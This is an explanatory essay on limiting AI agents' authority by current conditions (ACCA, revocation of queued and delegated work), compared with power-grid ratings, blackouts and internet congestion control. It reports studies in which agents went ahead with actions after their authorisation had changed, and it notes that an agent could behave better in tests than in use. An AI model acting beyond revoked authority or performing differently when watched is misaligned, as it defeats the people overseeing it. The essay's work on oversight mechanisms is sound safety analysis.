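Shajari's scheme, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), recomputes an agent's authority whenever something that justified it changes. Unlike earlier usage-control models, it records why the agent has its current authority, so software can withdraw that authority when the reason no longer holds.

The reasons are mostly evidence that the agent is competent in its current environment. A company could use the same mechanism to track whether anyone could repair the agent's mistakes, though ACCA wasn't designed for that.

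### From current state to current authority

The calculation starts from the current state. This includes the agent's model and tools, the health of the services it depends on, outside conditions such as market volatility, the people available to supervise, and the agent's recent behaviour. Software then selects the evidence that counts, such as test reports and the output of monitors. An item of evidence e counts at time t only if

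Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the state at that time. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired. It is applicable if the current state matches the assumptions behind it. One test report in Shajari's sample profile, for example, applies only while the agent runs a particular model, the market is no more than moderately volatile, and the price data are at most 30 seconds old.

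The evidence that counts supports claims, such as the claim that the trading strategy is sound. One claim can depend on others, as in the sample profile, where the claim that the agent can safely trade alone depends on nine others, including claims about its model, its data and the connection to the broker, and fails if any of them fails. A policy then uses the supported claims to set the agent's current authority, which covers the actions it may take, the size of each order, and whether a person must approve the order. This authority can never exceed the ceiling that the account's owner sets.

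Some facts affect authority directly. If the exchange halts trading, the policy can simply forbid orders, whatever the test reports show.

Genuine evidence may no longer apply after an agent changes. If the owner replaces the agent's model, the old test report still accurately records how the old model performed, but it is no longer evidence about the agent in use. The same can happen when an agent rewrites its own memory or learns a new skill, even if the change makes it more capable. An expiry date wouldn't catch this, because the report may not expire for months. The report is still worth keeping, since the old conditions may return.

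### An unchanged agent in a changed market

In the main trading test, the owner caps each order at $30,000, and in normal conditions the policy lets the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 without approval. The market then moves outside the range in which the agent was tested. The agent's model, instructions, tools and credentials have not changed, and the test report is still valid, but it does not apply to the new conditions. This leaves the claims about the model and strategy unsupported, so the claim that the agent can safely trade alone also fails. The policy then withdraws live trading and allows the agent only to propose practice orders of up to $1,000, which a person must approve. When the market returns to the tested range, the report applies again and the agent regains its earlier authority without new tests.

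The agent may still trade well in the disrupted market, but nobody has evidence that it will. The response is a policy choice, and the options include smaller positions, human approval of each order, and limiting the agent to advice. In another test, Shajari applied two policies to the same facts. The cautious policy led to the response described above, while the other let the agent keep trading live on its own, with orders of up to $5,000. The limit therefore depends on both the evidence and how much uncertainty someone decides to accept.

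Withdrawing live trading during a crash is also risky, because an agent that can't trade can't sell what it already holds. Shajari's list of actions separates reducing or closing a position from placing an order, so a policy could still allow the first two, but the reduced authority in the worked example includes neither. A policy that tightens limits in a crisis should leave either the agent or a person on duty able to reduce the exposure.

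The company that deletes obsolete customer records could apply the same chain to its backups. The evidence would be a trial restoration, and the claim would be that staff can restore 100 records. On weekdays, the policy would allow 5,000 deletions an hour while the claim holds and 500 when it doesn't. The trial would count as evidence only while last night's copy exists, the agent's commands can't reach that copy, and the backup program and database are the same versions as in the trial. At GitLab, theversions of the backup program and database didn't match. This check would have shown that a record of an earlier successful restoration, though genuine, no longer applied.

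### Permissions that outlive their reasons

Reducing an agent's authority doesn't stop an action that has already received approval. Shajari therefore gives the agent's authority a version number, which rises by one whenever the authority changes. Suppose the agent gets approval for an order under version 41 and the order goes into a queue. Before another program submits it, new evidence lowers the trading limit and the version becomes 42. If the program relies on the earlier approval, it will trade under the old limit. It should instead compare the order's version with the current one just before submitting, refuse the order, and let the agent apply again under version 42. Nobody edited a rule in this example, so a system that rechecked approvals only after a rule change would miss the problem.

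The version number doesn't catch every stale approval. An $8,000 order may be within a $10,000 limit but still need clearance from compliance staff. If they withdraw the clearance while the order is waiting, the agent's general authority doesn't change, so its version number doesn't either. Shajari proposes a second number for supporting facts like this clearance, but the prototype doesn't include it.

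Deployed products have had similar faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that the developers have since fixed. In 12, the agent did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter. The advisories don't show how often this happens, since they include only faults that somebody found and reported.

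Agents can't be relied on to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the authorisation rule, then changed the facts partway through. With a timely notice of the change, GPT, Fable and Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. In a set of coding tasks, the service that published the code at first checked only whether the code and its destination were unchanged, and it accepted all 12 releases whose approval had been withdrawn. It accepted none of these releases when it also checked the approval.

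A check can also go wrong by combining parts of different approvals. Suppose a support ticket changes from version 7 to version 8. An approval for version 7 is still in force, but someone has withdrawn the approval for version 8. If the software checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches the current ticket, both checks pass, even though no approval for version 8 is in force. Santos-Grueiro's rule requires a single approval that meets every condition.

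Checking the agent's authority when an order enters the queue is too early. Checking just before the order goes out is better, but the authority could still change between the check and the trade. To prevent this, the version check and the action have to be a single step, so that the action can't happen unless the version is current. The company could do this by storing the version number in its own database and making each delete command conditional on it. An outside broker that doesn't have the version number can't provide this protection. When one service holds the approvals and another holds the data, the first service in Santos-Grueiro's design issues an expiring, single-use reservation for one exact action. The second service uses up the reservation as it makes the change.

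Even then, as Shajari acknowledges, comparing versions can't reveal a change that nobody has reported. If the monitor reports a failed backup an hour late, every deletion in that hour passes the check.

### Stopping delegated and queued work

Many systems don't check whether a permission has been withdrawn until the agent's credential expires. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, points out that the number of unauthorised actions can then be as high as the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. In a simulation, an agent made 100 calls per time step with a credential that lasted 60 steps, so it made 6,000 calls after losing its authority. When the system sent the cancellation immediately but it took five steps to arrive, the agent made 500. When the credential expired after 50 uses, the agent made 50. These results follow from multiplication, so the simulation adds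 little to the argument. A limit on uses is safer for a fast agent because working faster doesn't let it take more actions with the same credential.

Suppose the company's backups fail just after its agent has received a credential that lasts an hour. At 5,000 deletions an hour, the agent will make about 50 more wrong deletions before the credential expires, and the company can now restore only ten. A credential good for 100 deletions would allow about one more error, or 100 instead of 5,000 if the agent were misreading every record. The agent would have to renew this credential 50 times an hour. An hourly cap would slow an agent that has lost its authority but wouldn't stop it. The 100-deletion limit applies to each credential separately, so ten helper agents with one credential each could make 1,000 deletions between them.

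Cancelling the agent's task may not stop it either. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks and found that actions can still take effect after a framework reports a cancellation or timeout, so the stop has to be enforced where the effect occurs. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine what this requires when the agent has delegated some of its work. Suppose the company's agent has put one batch of deletions in a queue and given another to a helper. The company cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent's program exit. Both batches may still go ahead, because the queue has already accepted one and the helper has its own token for the other.

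Zhu and Wang's procedure first retires the original grant of authority in a central record, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every system where an action could take effect then blocks anything that relies on the retired grant. The systems can't all start blocking at the same instant, so some actions may still get through, and the procedure requires a record of each one. It also tracks every piece of work passed between systems until the recipient accepts or refuses it, or it expires. Otherwise, two systems could each correctly report that they had nothing left to do while a message was in transit between them.

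If the helper also has permission from another department, it can continue with a task if that permission is sufficient by itself and the system formally switches the task to it. If the task needed both permissions, the helper must stop the task. At the end, the procedure reports that the old authority can have no further effect, that some work is still live, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. It never counts a system that doesn't reply as stopped.

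In Zhu and Wang's tests, a program tried to carry out an action it had scheduled before losing its authority. The action took effect in both runs that used only cancellation and in the one run that retired the grant without putting up a barrier. It failed in both runs with a barrier. It also failed after a restart and when another process was working from an out-of-date copy of the record. All 17 test cases ended as predicted, but they ran on one machine with no outside services. They show that the barrier is what stops a late action, but not whether a real supplier would install one correctly.

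If the company only wanted to tighten the limit, it could revoke the old grant and issue a smaller one, keeping the helpers' combined shares within the new total. It would also have to find any copies of the old permission in the agents' memory, because *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that each of five agent-memory systems sometimes failed to withhold revoked policies.

### What the trading prototype showed

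Shajari built the prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. The prototype passed all 93 of its automated tests, of which 48 cover the trading scenarios and 25 cover the general mechanism. The other 20 use an invented security-operations setting, and Shajari doesn't count them as evidence. Since the same researcher designed the scheme, the prototype and the tests, the results show that the prototype behaves as intended, but not that it would prevent losses in real trading.

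Within those limits, the prototype rejected a type of trade that the owner had never authorised, reduced the agent's authority when its model changed, and ignored a change to a dashboard's colour theme. It also rejected an order approved under version 1 after the version had risen to 2, and no call reached the broker. But this test handed the old order straight to the gateway, without a real queue. It also didn't show what would happen if the agent's authority changed after the order had left for an outside broker.

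The tests also fed each change directly to the program, so they don't show how soon a monitor would notice a market disruption. They don't cover delegated work, a gradual increase in authority from a low starting point, or any other field. Shajari assumes that nobody has falsified the evidence, and doesn't compare the scheme with simpler methods such as short-lived permissions. The scheme also can't allow for an agent that behaves better in tests than in use. Such an agent's test report could be genuine, current and from the right kind of market, and still be too favourable.

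### The costs of recomputing

The main drawback is probably the work of listing what each piece of evidence depends on. The prototype ignored the dashboard's colours because no evidence depended on them. It would also have ignored the version of a backup program if nobody had listed it as a dependency. Shajari doesn't claim to have shown that maintaining these lists takes less work than writing a rule by hand for each change that should reduce an agent's authority.

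A list that is too strict also causes trouble. If evidence applies only while price data are at most 30 seconds old, the agent could lose its authority to trade after a 31-second interruption. Shajari suggests restoring authority more slowly than it is withdrawn, so that the agent doesn't repeatedly lose and regain it.

Recalculating authority takes little computing time. It took about 3.6 microseconds in the prototype, although this excludes network delays and was measured in the security-operations setting. Santos-Grueiro's check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. The company's agent makes at most one deletion every 0.72 seconds, so it would hardly be affected. But a fault in the service that publishes the current version could halt the agent, because the system that carries out an action must refuse it or ask for a new decision if it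 can't confirm that version.

Changes in authority also interrupt work. The prototype has a single version number for all of an agent's authority, so any change cancels every approval the agent has not yet used, including those for unrelated actions. Suppose the company's agent has approval for 800 deletions and 40 emails when the backups fail. All 840 actions need a new decision, although the failure doesn't affect the emails. Software could make most of these decisions immediately, but a person spending 30 seconds on each would need seven hours. Any approvals still unused when the backups recover would lapse too, because the version number also rises when authority loosens. Shajari mentions separate version numbers for different tasks or kinds of action as a possible extension.

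An interruption can also leave a job half done, for example if the agent has removed a customer from the billing system but not from the mailing list. It helps to decide beforehand what the agent should do if it loses a permission partway through. In 12 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro's check blocked a release to the live system without warning. In 11 of them, the agent published the code to a separate test site, which it was allowed to use and which its instructions named as the fallback. The company could tell its agent to mark records for later deletion whenever it loses permission to delete them.

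## How power grids set limits by current conditions

Condition-based limits for AI agents exist mainly as proposals and prototypes, but power grids use similar limits every day. Engineers can calculate from the weather how much power a transmission line can safely carry, and US regulators have ordered operators to recalculate this limit every hour. Operators also keep reserves in case of failures. In 2003 and 2025, these arrangements failed and tens of millions of people lost power.

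### Why a line's limit depends on the weather

Current heats a transmission line, and the hot metal expands. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., explains that an overheated line can droop until it is close enough to something on the ground to short out. The metal can also anneal, permanently losing some of the strength that keeps the line taut. Each line therefore has a maximum operating temperature, and its rating is the largest current that doesn't push it above that temperature.

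Filleau, in *Impacts of FERC Order 881 on Utilities*, a presentation about the public utility Tacoma Power in Washington State, describes the calculation as a heat balance. Current and sunlight heat the line, while moving air and radiation cool it. At a steady temperature the two sides are equal:

I²·R + q_sun = q_air + q_rad

Here I is the current, R is the electrical resistance of one metre of line, and the other terms are the heat that each metre absorbs from the sun, loses to the air and radiates. Solving for the current at the maximum temperature gives the rating:

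I = √((q_air + q_rad − q_sun) / R)

At its maximum temperature of 100°C, a thick aluminium cable in 25°C air with a breeze of 2 feet per second loses about 111 watts per metre to the air and 34 by radiation, and gains 17 from the sun. These figures come from the industry's standard formulas, with typical values for the sunlight and the cable's surface. The current can add 111 + 34 − 17, or 128 watts per metre, without overheating the cable. The resistance is about 0.000061 ohms per metre, so the rating is √(128 / 0.000061), or about 1,450 amperes, which matches Filleau's figure for this cable.

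If the breeze doubles to 4 feet per second, the air carries off about 160 watts and the rating rises to about 1,700 amperes. In still air, it carries off only about 64 watts and the rating falls to about 1,150 amperes. Warming the air by ten degrees makes little difference by comparison. With the original breeze and air at 35°C, Filleau gives a rating of 1,344 amperes.

Some of Tacoma's lines were limited to a temperature of only 49°C, because they would have sagged too low if hotter. When the air was above 100°F (38°C), their ratings fell almost to zero. A cable kept within about ten degrees of the air temperature loses little heat, and sunlight replaces most of it.

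### Static, ambient-adjusted and dynamic ratings

A static rating assumes one set of weather conditions and stays the same all year, though many utilities use a different one for each season. An ambient-adjusted rating changes with air temperature and between day and night. A dynamic rating also accounts for conditions such as wind, cloud, or the line's tension and sag. Gentle, Priest and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Considerations for Dynamic Line Rating Deployment*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, point out that an ambient-adjusted rating needs only weather forecasts and models, whereas a dynamic one needs extra equipment on the line.

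| Rating | What changes it | When it may be too high |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | The weather is hotter or stiller than assumed |
| Ambient-adjusted | Air temperature and daylight | The wind drops, or local weather departs from the forecast |
| Dynamic | Also wind, sunshine, tension or sag | A sensor is wrong, or someone has tampered with it |

A static rating can be unsafe as well as wasteful. Gentle and colleagues show that the usual assumptions don't combine record heat with full sun and no wind, so a line's true capacity sometimes falls below its rating. If a utility fixed the example cable's rating at 1,450 amperes, it could overheat on a still day even if its operators never exceeded the limit.

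The same could happen to the company that uses an agent to delete obsolete customer records, because a fixed limit accounts only for the conditions that someone thought to include. The company's most cautious fixed limit, 125 deletions an hour, assumes that backups have failed and that mistakes go unnoticed for eight hours. If everyone were away on a public holiday and nobody noticed a mistake for 24 hours, the safe limit would be 10 / (0.01 × 24), or about 42 an hour.

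A limit that varies can have the same fault. In 2017 Tacoma Power began adjusting its line ratings for air temperature, with seven ratings covering 0°C to 30°C. But in June 2021 the city reached 41°C (105°F). When engineers calculated ratings for air that hot, they found that more than ten sections of line would be overloaded even with all equipment working. Some major lines would carry four or five times their rating.

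Tacoma fixed this mostly by measuring better. Filleau attributes about 80% of the increases in the lines' allowed temperatures to updated laser surveys and fuller use of the survey data. Crews also did physical work, such as tightening one important line, which raised its maximum allowed temperature from 49°C to 67°C. The programme cost about $500,000. The engineers also assumed stronger wind on hot days, based on local weather records going back to 1950. Under the new ratings, no line would be overloaded even at 115°F. Part of this improvement depends on the wind assumption, which may not hold along every stretch of line on the hottest afternoon.

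### Order 881

In December 2021 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission in the United States, issued Order 881. FERC (2021) explained that transmission line ratings based on worst-case assumptions about long-term weather left part of the grid's capacity unused. The order, FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), adds that a static rating can be too high when the air is hotter than assumed, which creates safety problems.

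The order requires transmission providers to recalculate ratings at least hourly from up-to-date temperature forecasts. They must use these ratings for service that ends within ten days, and seasonal ratings for anything later. The company could similarly set tonight's deletion limit from tonight's backup check, but it should schedule next month's work on more cautious assumptions.

FERC also allows a temporary alternate rating when safety or reliability requires one, but the provider must post each use on a website available to other parties. Owners must share their ratings and methods with market monitors. These rules partly answer the objection that a varying limit is hard to audit, because auditors can see how the owner calculated the limit and when someone departed from the calculation.

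Although wind strongly affects a line's capacity, FERC did not require dynamic ratings because it judged that the evidence did not yet support a mandate. It required only that regional grid operators be able to accept such ratings from owners who choose to use them. In June 2024, it proposed requiring dynamic ratings, according to Utility Dive.

The deadline for Order 881 was July 2025, but most of the large regional operators missed it with FERC's permission. In January 2024, New York's operator asked for an extension to the end of 2028 because it needed to upgrade hardware and software (FERC, 2024). MISO, the Midcontinent operator, later received an extension to the same date. PJM became the first to comply fully, on 4 March 2026. As of that month, the Southwest Power Pool planned to start on 1 September, New England on 15 December and California on 17 December.

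The delays are expensive. In a statement on MISO's extension, a FERC commissioner cited an estimate by MISO's independent market monitor that customers paid an extra half a billion dollars in 2023 and 2024 because the region lacked temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings. Utility Dive quotes a technology supplier's estimate that the new ratings add 15% to 40% to a line's capacity. PJM cites research for the US Department of Energy that found gains of 10% to 40% in cold and windy weather, but ambient-adjusted ratings don't account for wind, so they can't deliver all of that gain.

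The heat balance takes a few lines of arithmetic, but putting the resulting ratings into use took years. Tacoma alone needed about 6,000 ratings to cover its cable types, temperature steps, day and night, and normal and emergency use. It then needed software to select the right rating and send forecasts for each of the next 240 hours. PJM had to change its monitoring, reliability studies and electricity market, using forecasts for 47 weather regions. A company that makes its agents' limits depend on backups would face a smaller version of this problem, because every program that enforces a limit would have to receive and use the new value.

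Grid ratings also depend on the weakest component. Gentle and colleagues note that this is usually the cable, but Tacoma also checks the switches and substation equipment and uses the lowest result. The company should also use its lowest limit. If its backup holds 100 lost records but its staff can restore only 30 in an acceptable time, its capacity to absorb errors is 30 records.

### Allowing for the next failure

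When a power line fails, its power immediately moves to the other lines and can overload them, even if every line was within its rating before the failure. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one component.

Suppose three identical lines supply a city, share the load equally and can carry 1,000 megawatts each. Together they could carry 3,000, but the operator allows only 2,000 so that two lines can carry the full load if the third fails. While one line is out for maintenance, the operator allows only 1,000, because a second failure would leave a single line. The permitted load depends on how many lines are working, even though the operator applies the same criterion throughout.

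Most equipment can carry extra current for a short time without damage. Order 881 therefore requires emergency ratings, which specify the amount and the duration. If each of the three lines can carry 1,200 megawatts for an hour, the operator can allow a total of 2,400 in normal use, as long as it can reduce the flow within an hour of a failure. Similarly, the company's staff might restore an extra 50 records by working late one evening, but the company shouldn't count on that every day.

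Operators apply the same reasoning to generation, keeping enough spare capacity ready to replace the largest single source that could fail. If the largest plant produces 1,200 megawatts, the reserve has to be at least that large. If that plant then shuts for maintenance and the next largest produces 900, the reserve can shrink to 900. In continental Europe, the fastest reserves have to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

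The size of such a reserve depends on how much a failure would take away, not on how often failures happen. That makes it attractive for agents, whose error rates are hard to know. But a power plant can't lose more than it produces, whereas an agent's misunderstanding has no maximum size unless someone sets one. The company could do this by issuing a credential that expires after 100 deletions, then waiting two hours for complaints before issuing another. One misunderstanding could then destroy at most 100 records before someone noticed, which is the number that healthy backups can restore on a weekday. The agent would average 50 deletions an hour, the same limit the company would get by treating every recent deletion as possibly wrong.

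### Normal, alert and emergency

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires each transmission operator to classify its grid's condition while the grid is running. The three states below apply before a blackout, and separate states cover the blackout itself and restoring power afterward.

| State | Main conditions | What the operator may do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The grid is within its limits and could survive every failure on the operator's list | Adjust transformers, switch equipment, move planned maintenance, change plants' output |
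| Alert | The grid is within its limits, but a listed failure would breach them, or reserves have been more than 20% short for over 30 minutes and nothing can replace them | Use the same measures to return to normal |
| Emergency | The grid has breached a limit, a defence plan is active, or essential control-room tools have been unavailable for over 30 minutes | Also cut cross-border capacity already sold, if other measures are impossible and the operators involved agree |

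Some actions are permitted in more than one grid state. Operators may in some cases disconnect customers by hand even in the normal or alert state, but they must then assess the effects together with the affected companies. In an emergency, they need to coordinate only as far as possible.

The alert state is useful because it begins before customers are affected. The company could define one for the morning after a backup fails. It could still restore most records from the previous night's copy, but a second failure would leave it with only invoices and old emails.

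As a grid's condition worsens, its operators gain authority and its users lose some. The company's rules should work the same way. When the company's backups fail, the agent should lose authority to delete records, but the administrators should gain whatever powers they need to stop the agent and repair the damage. These extra powers can have an end date. On 20 July 2026, during hot weather, the Southwest Power Pool declared an energy emergency and asked the US energy secretary for an order granting powers that would expire at the end of the next day (request reproduced in DOE, 2026).

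### The 2003 blackout

The European regulation treats the loss of grid-monitoring tools for more than 30 minutes as an emergency, even if nothing else is wrong. The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada shows why such a rule is useful.

At 2:14 that afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stopped working, and its operators didn't realise for over an hour. A neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no matching alarm and discounted the call. The regional coordinator, MISO, couldn't warn them in time because its own software for estimating the grid's condition was effectively unavailable for most of the afternoon. At one point an engineer fixed a fault in that software but forgot to switch its automatic runs back on.

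Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their ratings. The ratings applied only if there was enough clear space below the lines, and FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. As each line failed, the others had to carry more. Shortly after 4:05 another important line disconnected, and within minutes the failure had spread across much of the north-east. The blackout eventually cut off about 61,800 megawatts of demand, and about 50 million people lost power. The US-Canadian task force concluded that operators could probably have prevented this by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last of these lines failed.

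If the European rule had applied, FirstEnergy would have been in an emergency from 2:44, about 20 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. But its operators would also have needed to know that the alarms had stopped working. A monitor that only reports problems is silent both when it is broken and when nothing is wrong. The company's agent should therefore keep its higher limit only while it has recent reports that the backups are working. If the reports stop, the limit should fall to the one for failed backups.

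### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from the European association of transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years. An expert panel of 49 members from grid operators, coordination centres and regulators found that many factors combined to cause it and that the main problem was excessive voltage.

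Operators control voltage largely with reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded lines tend to raise it.

In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, reducing exports and reconnecting lines, and the oscillations died down. But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* emphasises that these measures also raised the voltage. This left the grid with less protection against overvoltage.

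From 12:32 the voltage rose quickly. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Their settings kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to output, so they also absorbed less of it, which raised the voltage further. At 12:32:57 protective equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The grid lost another 727 megawatts 19 seconds later, and 928 more within about two seconds after that. Each loss removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, making the next loss more likely. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last connection to the rest of Europe.

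Several margins that should have stopped this were too small or didn't work:

- **The voltage limit.** Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's upper limit was 420. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The gap between an acceptable voltage and one at which plants could disconnect was therefore five kilovolts or nothing.
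- **The protection settings.** Some plants would disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. For these plants, the margin was negative.
- **The reactors.** Spain had large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) puts the share in use at 12:32 at about 58%. Operators had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect them.
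- **The last line of defence.** Automatic plans to disconnect customers worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers helps with a shortage, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Power Magazine puts the lost generation at just over 2,500 megawatts in 78 seconds, less than the sudden 3,000-megawatt loss that Europe's reserves are meant to cover. Spain was protected against a loss of that size, but not against the way this one happened. Similarly, the company's backups offer no protection if its agent leaks private records.

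Interested parties disagree about how far Spain's grid was at fault. *Red Electrica presents report incident 28 April and proposes recommendations* (2025), by Spain's grid operator, concludes that the events far exceeded the N-1 criterion. The number of disconnections did, but each one helped to cause the next. A review by the research institute EPRI, sponsored by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, found that Spain's voltage had repeatedly exceeded its limits before that day. Both sponsors own power plants and have their own reasons to blame the grid operator. The expert panel's simulations are better evidence, and they indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

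The panel recommended that Spain keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, connect its reactors automatically and show operators how much reactive capacity remains. It also recommended realistic tests every three years for the plants that restart a dead grid, because several attempts to restart parts of Spain's grid had failed. Some regions were without power for up to 16 hours.

Recomputing limits at intervals can be too slow to prevent a collapse. European operators must check at least every 15 minutes whether their grid could survive the next failure, but Spain's grid went from a voltage within its permitted range to a blackout in about 90 seconds. Checking more often would have helped only if something could also have acted on the result within seconds. Without such a fast response, protection has to come from a safety margin already in place.

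### What carries over to AI agents

Under the N-1 criterion, a limit can change from hour to hour while the rule behind it stays fixed. An auditor can check the rule once, then check whether the operators applied it to accurate readings. The company could likewise promise never to have more possible errors outstanding than it can repair, and limit deletions accordingly.

Engineers' confidence in line ratings is harder to carry over to AI agents. The heat balance will still apply to the same cable tomorrow, and engineers can test it by measuring the cable's temperature. No equivalent formula gives an agent's error rate. The company can only estimate that rate from past work, and one misread column could change it completely. People can also deliberately mislead an agent. Line ratings are less exposed to deception because they depend on the weather, although an attacker might tamper with the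 sensors that report it.

Grid operators can also see trouble more directly, because meters show an overload almost immediately. A line that hasn't yet sagged too far will cool when the current falls. When an AI agent deletes the wrong record, the deletion looks like a correct one until someone needs the record, and slowing the agent down doesn't restore it.

However, the failures in 2003 and 2025 involved overgrown trees, dead alarms, wrong settings and equipment that staff couldn't connect in time, not faulty heat formulas. A company's backups and repair staff are much more like these parts of a grid than a cable of known resistance, so they need regular inspection and trial runs.

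The company can use the grid's methods most safely by treating its agent as a component that might fail completely. It would then adjust the agent's limit to its backups and staffing, which it can at least inspect, without relying on an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. This would make the agent much slower.

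## How congestion control sets limits by feedback

A grid operator can calculate a transmission line's limit in advance from the weather, but a computer can't calculate in advance how fast it can send data over the internet. The data travel in small blocks called packets, which pass through a chain of routers. Each router holds arriving packets in a queue until the next link is free. If packets arrive faster than the router can forward them, the queue fills up and the router discards any packets that don't fit. The sender doesn't know how fast the slowest link is, how many other computers are using it, or when one of them will start or stop. Under congestion control, each sender adjusts its speed according to the few signs it gets of how full the network is.

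### The collapses of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) traces much of the trouble to the way computers retransmitted data. A receiver acknowledges each packet it gets, and if the sender gets no acknowledgement before a timer runs out, it treats the packet as lost and sends it again. On a busy network, delays become longer and more erratic. At 75% of capacity, the round-trip time can vary by a factor of sixteen, but the timer in the official specification could cope only with loads up to about 30%. Senders therefore retransmitted packets that were still waiting in a queue, and the duplicates made the queues longer.

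The packets were resent to repair losses, but they used up capacity that the original packets needed. Something similar could happen at the company that uses an agent to delete obsolete customer records. If worried customers each call three times and staff open a new repair job for every call, the duplicate jobs will take up time that staff need for restoring records.

Jacobson and Karels based their remedy on a principle they call conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily, the sender puts a new packet into the network only when an acknowledgement shows that an old one has left. The number of packets a sender may have in transit at once is its window. A new connection starts with a window of one packet and doubles it every round trip. As it nears the limit, it adds only one packet per round trip. The sender halves its window whenever a packet goes missing, because transmission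 faults rarely destroy packets on most paths and a missing packet nearly always means that a queue has overflowed.

This rule of adding a constant and cutting by a fraction is called additive increase and multiplicative decrease, or AIMD. The sender has to keep adding because nothing in the network indicates spare capacity. If two connections share a link equally and one ends, half the link stays idle until the other sender sends more. The increases are small because a network fills easily and empties slowly. A sender that increased by a fraction each time would speed up too quickly to avoid overshooting.

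In one test, four computers each sent a megabyte over the same slow link. The router's queue could hold 50 packets, and each computer could have 32 in transit, so any two could overfill it. Without the new rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions. One connection got 8 kilobytes a second while another got 0.5, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the rule, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the four connections together used the link's full capacity.

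### How unequal senders become equal

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, worked out why AIMD also leads to fair shares. In their model, a sender gets information only about whether the network is overloaded, not about the network's capacity, the number of other senders or how much they are sending.

Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 60 units. One sends 10 units and the other 40, and each adds one unit per round. After six rounds they are sending 16 and 46. The total of 62 exceeds the link's capacity, so both halve their rates, to 8 and 23. This narrows the gap between them from 30 to 15. They then start adding again until the next overload.

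| Cut | Rates before | Rates after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 and 46 | 8 and 23 | 15 |
| Second | 23 and 38 | 11.5 and 19 | 7.5 |
| Third | 26.5 and 34 | 13.25 and 17 | 3.75 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. If each sender instead cut its rate by 10 units, the rates would go from 16 and 46 to 6 and 36, and the gap would stay at 30. If both senders raised and lowered their rates by the same fraction, the larger sender's rate would always be four times the smaller one's.

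The total, however, keeps climbing to just over 60 and falling back to about 30, so in this simple model the senders use roughly three quarters of the capacity on average. Larger increases would reach the limit sooner but overshoot it by more. Chiu and Jain also assume that all senders get the same signal at the same time, and say that convergence is no longer certain if the delays differ drastically.

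Because AIMD needs so little communication, engineers have used it for other shared resources. Ferraro, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *On Unique Ergodicity Of Coupled AIMD Flows*, mention electric-vehicle charging and smart grids. They call the moment total demand reaches supply a "capacity event".

### What delay does

In the example, both senders learn about an overload immediately. If they learned of it five rounds later, they would still pass the limit at 16 and 46, but they would keep increasing their rates until they were sending 21 and 51. The total would then be 72, which is 12 units over capacity instead of 2.

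Delayed feedback can also make senders cut their rates too far. Six rounds were overloaded, so after the first cut the senders will receive signals of five more overloads that happened before it. If they halved their rates for each of the six overloads, their combined rate would fall from 72 units to about one. Senders on the internet are therefore supposed to react at most once per round trip, however many signs of congestion they receive.

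Designers have to choose between steadiness and speed. A sender that reacts strongly to every change has trouble settling, while one that reacts weakly may lose packets or leave capacity unused (Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2022, *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*). The original rule has become slow to recover as networks have sped up. A sender that cuts its packets in transit from 1,000 to 500 needs 500 round trips to get back to 1,000, because it adds only one per round trip.

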